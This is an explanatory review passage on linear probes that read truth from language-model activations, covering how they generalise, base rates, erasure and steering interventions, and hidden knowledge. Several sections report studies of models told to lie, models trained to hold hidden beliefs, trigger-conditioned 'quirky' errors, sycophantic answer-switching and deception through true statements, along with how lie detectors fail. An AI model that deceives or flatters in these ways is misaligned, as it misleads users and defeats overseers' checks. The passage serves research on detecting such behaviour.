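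We have less evidence about whether probes generalise across languages. Azaria and Mitchell tested only English, though they expected a probe trained in one language to work in another. There is some reason to doubt this, at least for smaller models, because some models had to learn facts almost separately in English and Arabic.

A probe may fail to transfer even if the model has a general truth direction. Many different lines may separate the training statements equally well, and training may produce a probe that uses one that works only for those statements. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance. Training on more than one set raised the scores for Qwen2-7B by about 30 points on two of the tests.

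Ying and colleagues got a similar result by training one probe on all their kinds of statement, which shows that a single weighted sum of activations can work for all of them. But with 8,192 activations, such a sum might combine several signals, each useful for a different subject. To investigate this, they repeatedly found a truth direction, removed it from the activations and searched again. Some of the directions worked across all subjects, and others worked for only one. A model can therefore have both general and specialised truth directions, and a probe trained on one subject may use a mixture of them.

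### What is true and what the model will say

In ordinary training data, a true statement is usually also the one the model would make. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated what is true from what the model says. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They used 12 sets of questions and eight models of up to 12 billion parameters.

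They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts. For Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same, so a probe might have learned to detect either one. On Bob's prompts the two differed, and probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful predictor. When they trained it on easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% (an AUROC of roughly 0.79). Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in this harder test, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions.

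These results are some of the strongest evidence for the view that models represent truth separately from what they say. However, each probe was trained and tested on the same model and the same kind of question, which makes the task easier.

Probes can also pick up the answer a model plans to give. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Long and colleagues told models to assess statements truthfully or deceptively. A linear probe could predict the model's answer in either case, most accurately around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The instruction to deceive also changed the activations related to truth. So a researcher who trains a probe only on honest answers can't assume that the probe detects truth rather than the model's upcoming answer.

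In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Both activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, remained fairly accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

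### Role-play and obedience

A probe might also detect what a certain kind of speaker would say. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models learn to group the truthful and untruthful writers in their training text. A pattern of activations could then indicate that the speaker is generally truthful, whether or not the particular statement is true.

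von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a member of the ruling party in George Orwell's *1984*. They asked questions on which the role's beliefs were wrong, and kept only those that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. At first they compared the assistant's true answers with the false answers it gave in the role. Most earlier probes did well, but they could have succeeded just by recognising the instruction to play a role. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play instruction.

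They also built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually goes with it. In one, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one. In another, the model was told to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

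| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same role-play instruction | False answer more probable | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts as chatbot answers | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
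| The researchers' new mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes weren't measuring how probable an answer was. But when instructions called for a wrong answer, all four of the older probes in the table nearly always scored it above the correct one. A chatbot's training rewards both honesty and following instructions, so a probe for one can easily pick up the other.

The new probe's training data included yes-or-no questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with labels based on the facts. Its perfect score on obedience is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues point out. Its score on role-play is better evidence, because its training data included no role-play. But a probe that passes these tests may still confuse truth with something else. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly when truth conflicted with probability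 or obedience, but only 0.17 on role-play.

Ying and colleagues also studied flattery, comparing cases where a model kept its answer with cases where it changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.62 on these cases with the chatbot version of Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.74 with the corresponding model before chatbot training. Chatbot training seems to have made this kind of falsehood look less like other kinds.

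None of these experiments fully separates truth from common assertion. If a model accepts a popular myth, a probe should classify the myth as true if it reads the model's beliefs, but not if it detects truth. Von Klinski and colleagues left out these cases by keeping only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. This was reasonable for studying lies, but their best probe may therefore track what the model normally asserts, which is reliable only where the training text was reliable.

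### Statements that don't fit two labels

A logistic probe assigns every input a probability of being true, even if the input is a question or a sentence about an imaginary city. Nothing in its training makes it output 0.5 in such cases. A high score for "Norvale is the capital of Brunia" would not be evidence of any fact about Brunia, because the country does not exist.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore uses a probe with more than two classes and combines it with conformal prediction, a method that can return several possible labels when the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. The method uses labelled examples to set how readily it returns extra labels, so that the right label is among those returned at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only if new statements resemble the labelled ones, and the transfer experiments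 cast doubt on that.

Truth probes can also miss deception that uses true statements. If a child who broke a vase answers "The cat was in the room", the answer may be both true and misleading. A perfect truth probe would correctly classify it as true and so miss the deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably deceive with true statements.

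### Base rates

Most of these experiments use about as many true statements as false ones. That proportion affects how much we can learn from a probe's verdict. Suppose a probe is right about 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones. If a share b of the statements are true, then

P(true | probe's verdict is "true") = 0.95b / [0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)].

If a probe correctly classifies 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones, and half the statements are true, its verdict of "true" is right 95% of the time. But suppose a researcher who knows no geography lists ten cities for each of 100 countries, including the capital, and uses the probe to find the capitals. Only 100 of the 1,000 statements are true. The probe will classify about 95 of them as true, along with about 45 of the 900 false ones, so its verdict of "true" is right in only 95 of 140 cases, or about 68%. The AUROC would be the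 same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of statements that are true.

We also have to decide which group to count any one statement in, so the generality problem comes back. In the invented figures about Palau, the model was right about 98% of capitals but only 40% of rarely mentioned towns. Suppose the probe classifies the model's answer, "Ngerulmud", as false. Out of 1,000 answers about capitals, the probe would correctly reject 19 of the 20 false ones and wrongly reject 49 of the 980 true ones, so a verdict of "false" would be right only 28% of the time. For rarely mentioned towns, it would be right 97% of the time.

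This calculation assumes that the probe is equally accurate for both groups, which is unlikely. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did better on cities than on chemical elements, and they suspected that the models' training data contained more about cities. If so, a probe's accuracy on well-known capitals would be a poor guide to its accuracy on obscure ones such as Ngerulmud, where users need the probe more.

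## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can tell which way a bird is facing from two activations that have no effect on the network's answer. To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Harding builds this into a test of whether a set of activations represents a property, with three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
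- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong.

Harding counts a successful probe as enough for the information criterion. The other two require interventions.

### Erasing, altering and correcting

Suppose a language model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and the activations at some layer seem to indicate which city is the capital.

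| Intervention | What the researcher does | Result if the model uses the information |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | Removes the information about which city it is | "Canberra" loses probability to other cities |
| Alter | Makes the activations indicate Melbourne | The model answers "Melbourne" |
| Correct | Finds a model whose activations indicate Sydney, and makes them indicate Canberra | The model's answer improves |

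The output has to change in the right way. In an example from Harding, a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If a researcher erases the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" 99% of the time instead, that change would not show that the model had been using the information. If a researcher erases the information about which city is Australia's capital, the model should still name a city when asked for the capital, and if it starts writing in French, the researcher has probably just damaged it.

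If erasing the information changes what the model does, that meets part of the condition about controlling behaviour. Altering the information shows more if the output changes to match what the altered activations indicate. For example, if activations altered to indicate that Melbourne is Australia's capital also led the model to direct people visiting parliament to Melbourne, they would be working much as a belief does.

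If correction, which replaces a wrong value, improves the output, we have some reason to call the earlier value a mistake. But Harding measures improvement by whatever task the researcher is studying, and for a model that only has to predict text, a truer state can make the output worse. None of the three interventions tests where the state came from. A model trained on forged documents about baking temperatures could pass the first two tests as easily as one trained on real cookbooks.

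These interventions are hard to carry out because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information. Harding's test uses probes as substitutes for those layers. An erasure should make every plausible probe for the property less certain and leave probes for other properties mostly unchanged. Researchers can't train every plausible probe, so they have to use several and choose which other properties to check.

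### Information that a network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a similar network trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%.

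Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The networks had started with embeddings already trained on other text. In a related test, starting with random embeddings instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased what a probe finds to test directly whether the network uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

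In the bird classifier, the two activations are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, depending on the bird's direction. Removing the difference between them makes both 2, so no probe can tell the directions apart. If the next layer depends only on the sum of the activations, the label stays the same. But if a unit in that layer subtracts one activation from the other, its total becomes 0, and anything that depended on the bird's direction may change.

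Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the activations from which the language model BERT predicts words. Removing many directions would damage any network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
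|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the starts of phrases fairly well, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Although they studied only six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no clear relation between a probe's accuracy for a property and how much erasing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

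This test was easy because BERT could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, erasing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use this information slightly. It may also have used the information in an earlier layer, in which case erasing it later would make no difference.

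### Turning false statements into true ones

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) altered a model's internal information about whether a statement is true. They found a truth direction by subtracting the model's average activations for false statements from its average activations for true ones. Adding this difference to the activations for a false statement should make them resemble those for a true one.

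Marks and Tegmark found this direction using statements about which countries cities are in, along with negated versions. They then tried it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt gave the model two statements labelled true or false, followed by a new statement for it to label. They shifted the activations at the end of the new statement, before the position where the model had to produce the label.

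To measure the effect, they subtracted the probability of "FALSE" from the probability of "TRUE", and averaged the result over many statements. If D is this average, the effect of shifting false statements towards true is

(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises D for the false statements to 0.4. The effect is then 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels the shifted false statements true as confidently as it does the true ones.

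For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the effect was 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. When Marks and Tegmark used the direction of a logistic probe trained on the same statements, the effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. Yet the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations. The first is t + m and the second is m, where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and m depends on something else, such as the length of the sentence. A probe can recover t by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. But to change t from 0 to 1 without changing m, we have to add 1 to the first activation and leave the second alone. If we move along the probe's direction, adding 0.5 to the first and subtracting 0.5 from the second, t rises by 1 but m falls by 0.5. The model may then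 respond as if the sentence were shorter as well as true. Moving along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements avoids this problem if the two groups have the same average length.

Marks and Tegmark also found a direction using nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, by taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. Shifting the Spanish statements along this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Probes trained on this text did badly at classifying statements whenever true statements tended to be improbable. But among the Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so this test can't fully separate changing a statement's truth from changing its probability. Testing the shift on negated translations would help, because in those the correlation was −0.89.

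The result is still strong evidence that activations along the truth direction affect how the model labels statements. But the model only had to label statements. If a shift made it label "Canberra is the capital of Peru" as true, we would also want to know whether it used that claim in other tasks, such as advising someone who wants to visit Peru's capital.

### Which part of a truth direction matters

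In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues took a truth direction that affected a model's answers and looked for the parts of it that caused the effect. The model was the chatbot version of Gemma-2-9B, which they told to answer factual questions incorrectly.

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large set. The patterns are called features, and this autoencoder had 16,384 of them. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

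They then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the truth direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The 16 best-aligned features changed the probe's reading about three times as much as the 16 shared features did, but changed the model's answers only about half as often. So a probe's weights alone can't show which features a model uses. The probe was still useful when Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active each feature was. The 16 features they chose this way changed 17.6% of the answers.

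In a test on 800 statements, a model told to lie answered "True" to 710 of them. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Some imbalance was likely because the model had answered "True" so often, but its accuracy also fell, from 40% to 33%, so at least 70 of the 86 statements must have been true. By contrast, at most 45% of the model's original "True" answers had been correct. The features therefore seem to have responded to truth, rather than simply favouring the word "True", and to have pushed the model towards answering truthfully despite the instruction to lie.

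Removing the whole truth direction left more than 80% of the answers unchanged. The model may have reached them another way, or its preference for them may have been too strong for the removal to reverse. The study covered mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so we don't know how common the pattern is.

### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can make a network behave in a way it never would on real inputs. Suppose a unit in the bird classifier subtracts the second of our two activations from the first, then subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For real pictures the difference between the activations is 2 or −2, so the unit always outputs 0. A researcher who wants the activations to strongly indicate a left-facing bird might set them to 5 and −1. The difference is now 6, the unit outputs 3, and the label may change. If it does, the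 classifier will seem to use the bird's direction, even though the change came from a unit that is inactive for real pictures.

Harding points out that an intervention may push activations far from their usual values, and that the strange effects can grow with each later layer. Small changes are safer, but even they can produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally. For example, one unit might be active for birds facing left and another for birds facing right, but never both for the same bird. Forcing both on could activate a normally inactive pathway, even if each unit stays within its normal range.

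Researchers can instead copy activations from a real input. Marks and Tegmark did this to decide where to make their shifts. They ran the model on a prompt that ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and copied its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". Copied activations are realistic, but they can differ from the ones they replace in more than truth. In this case, they also carry information about which city the sentence mentions. Harding adds that the method assumes the model correctly represented the input the activations came from, which is often what we want to find out.

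Erasing a property can also damage other information, because many properties share the same activations. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the erased property back as extra numbers and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech, so losing that property could account for nearly all the damage. It recovered to only 73.8% for grammatical relations between words, so that erasure had probably removed other information as well.

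An intervention can also miss information that the network does use. Later layers may have a back-up route that hides the effect of an erasure. Erasing everything that linear probes can find may also leave information that a more complex probe, or the network itself, can extract. So an erasure that has no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Harding suggests checking how each later layer's provisional prediction changes, and not only the final output, because there is less processing in between to hide or distort the effect.

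### Answers that a model doesn't give

The information that a model fails to use may include the right answer to a question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method they tried based on the model's output probabilities.

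Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one answer. This made little difference when the model was usually right. But in some groups of questions, where it was usually wrong or gave no answer much more often than the others, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. Part of this gain may come from how they formed the groups. If a group contains only questions where the most common answer is wrong, choosing the most common answer always fails, and a random choice will sometimes do better. The probes also transferred poorly to new kinds of task, where they rarely did better than the output probabilities.

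Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a formal definition of what such a model knows. They take all the plausible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and score every answer by some method. The degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

In their definition, K is averaged over different wordings of the question, and a model knows a fact fully if K is 1 for every wording. The result depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

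One question Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. They show scores for six answers, of which "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct and four are wrong, making 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Ranking the answers by these probabilities put the correct answer above the wrong one in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true got 5 pairs right, and a probe got all 8.

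The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. A linear probe trained on other questions then scored every answer. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. This is a relative difference, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

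In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This limits the probe's practical value, because it can't select an answer the model never produces. Using the probe to select from the model's own answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

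### Is this knowledge?

Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but someone who recognises a name they couldn't recall can say so and go on to use it. In the Volvo case, when Gemma was asked about each answer in turn, it gave the correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.98, and only the researchers' probe distinguished them.

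A high K also doesn't mean that anything in the model marks the answer as true. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first as the maker of the bus, and by the definition its ranking was perfect. But it gave that answer a score of only 0.47, rating even the best answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Researchers could test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and checking whether the missing answer appears. Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier studies that steered models to correct answers on questions they had got wrong. This resembles Harding's correction, but steering a model towards truthfulness in general may work without correcting any particular fact, so the studies don't show what the model was using before it was steered.

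The gap between internal and external knowledge may also depend on whether the methods used to measure them are trained. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on the activations but used the output probabilities without training. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on both for questions about pictures, and could identify an object's colour nearly as well from a few dozen output scores as from the activations. If the same were true of stored facts, a trained external method might close much of the gap. The knowledge would then not count as hidden under the definition, although a person reading the model's answers still wouldn't see it. Colours in a picture are quite different from facts stored in the weights, so the result may not apply to them.

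### Did the probe learn it from the labels?

Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts they tested out of the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't have learned from its labels who makes the Volvo B58. It could still have learned general signs of a good answer. Its correct examples were the model's first-choice answers, while its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so the probe may have learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability. But that preference would lower the score of an answer the model never gave in 1,000 attempts, so it can't explain the most striking result, in which the probe favored such an answer.

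Another shortcut might explain the result. The probe could have learned to prefer properly written names of the right kind, and the correct answers that the model never gave came from a database of such names. Researchers could check this by adding wrong answers from the same database that the model had also never given, such as writers of other books. If the probe ranked those as high as the correct answers, it would be responding to something other than the fact.

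Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tried to avoid the problem by using no correct labels. They trained language models further on arithmetic problems and rewarded their answers at random, so the rewards couldn't have taught the models which answers were right.

Mao and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-2, saved earlier and later in its training, by training both further on the same answers with the same random rewards. In the best run for each, accuracy rose from 2.5% to 9.5% for the earlier version and from 13.5% to 80% for the later one. The researchers suggest that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using well, and that training on random rewards sometimes happened to strengthen them.

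This is evidence about a skill rather than a stored fact. Because the training changed the model's weights, the result shows what the model could easily learn to do rather than what it could already do. The average gains over 16 runs were also much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later stage and 0.6 for the earlier one. Although the rewards contained no correct answers, Mao and colleagues needed the correct answers to identify the best run.
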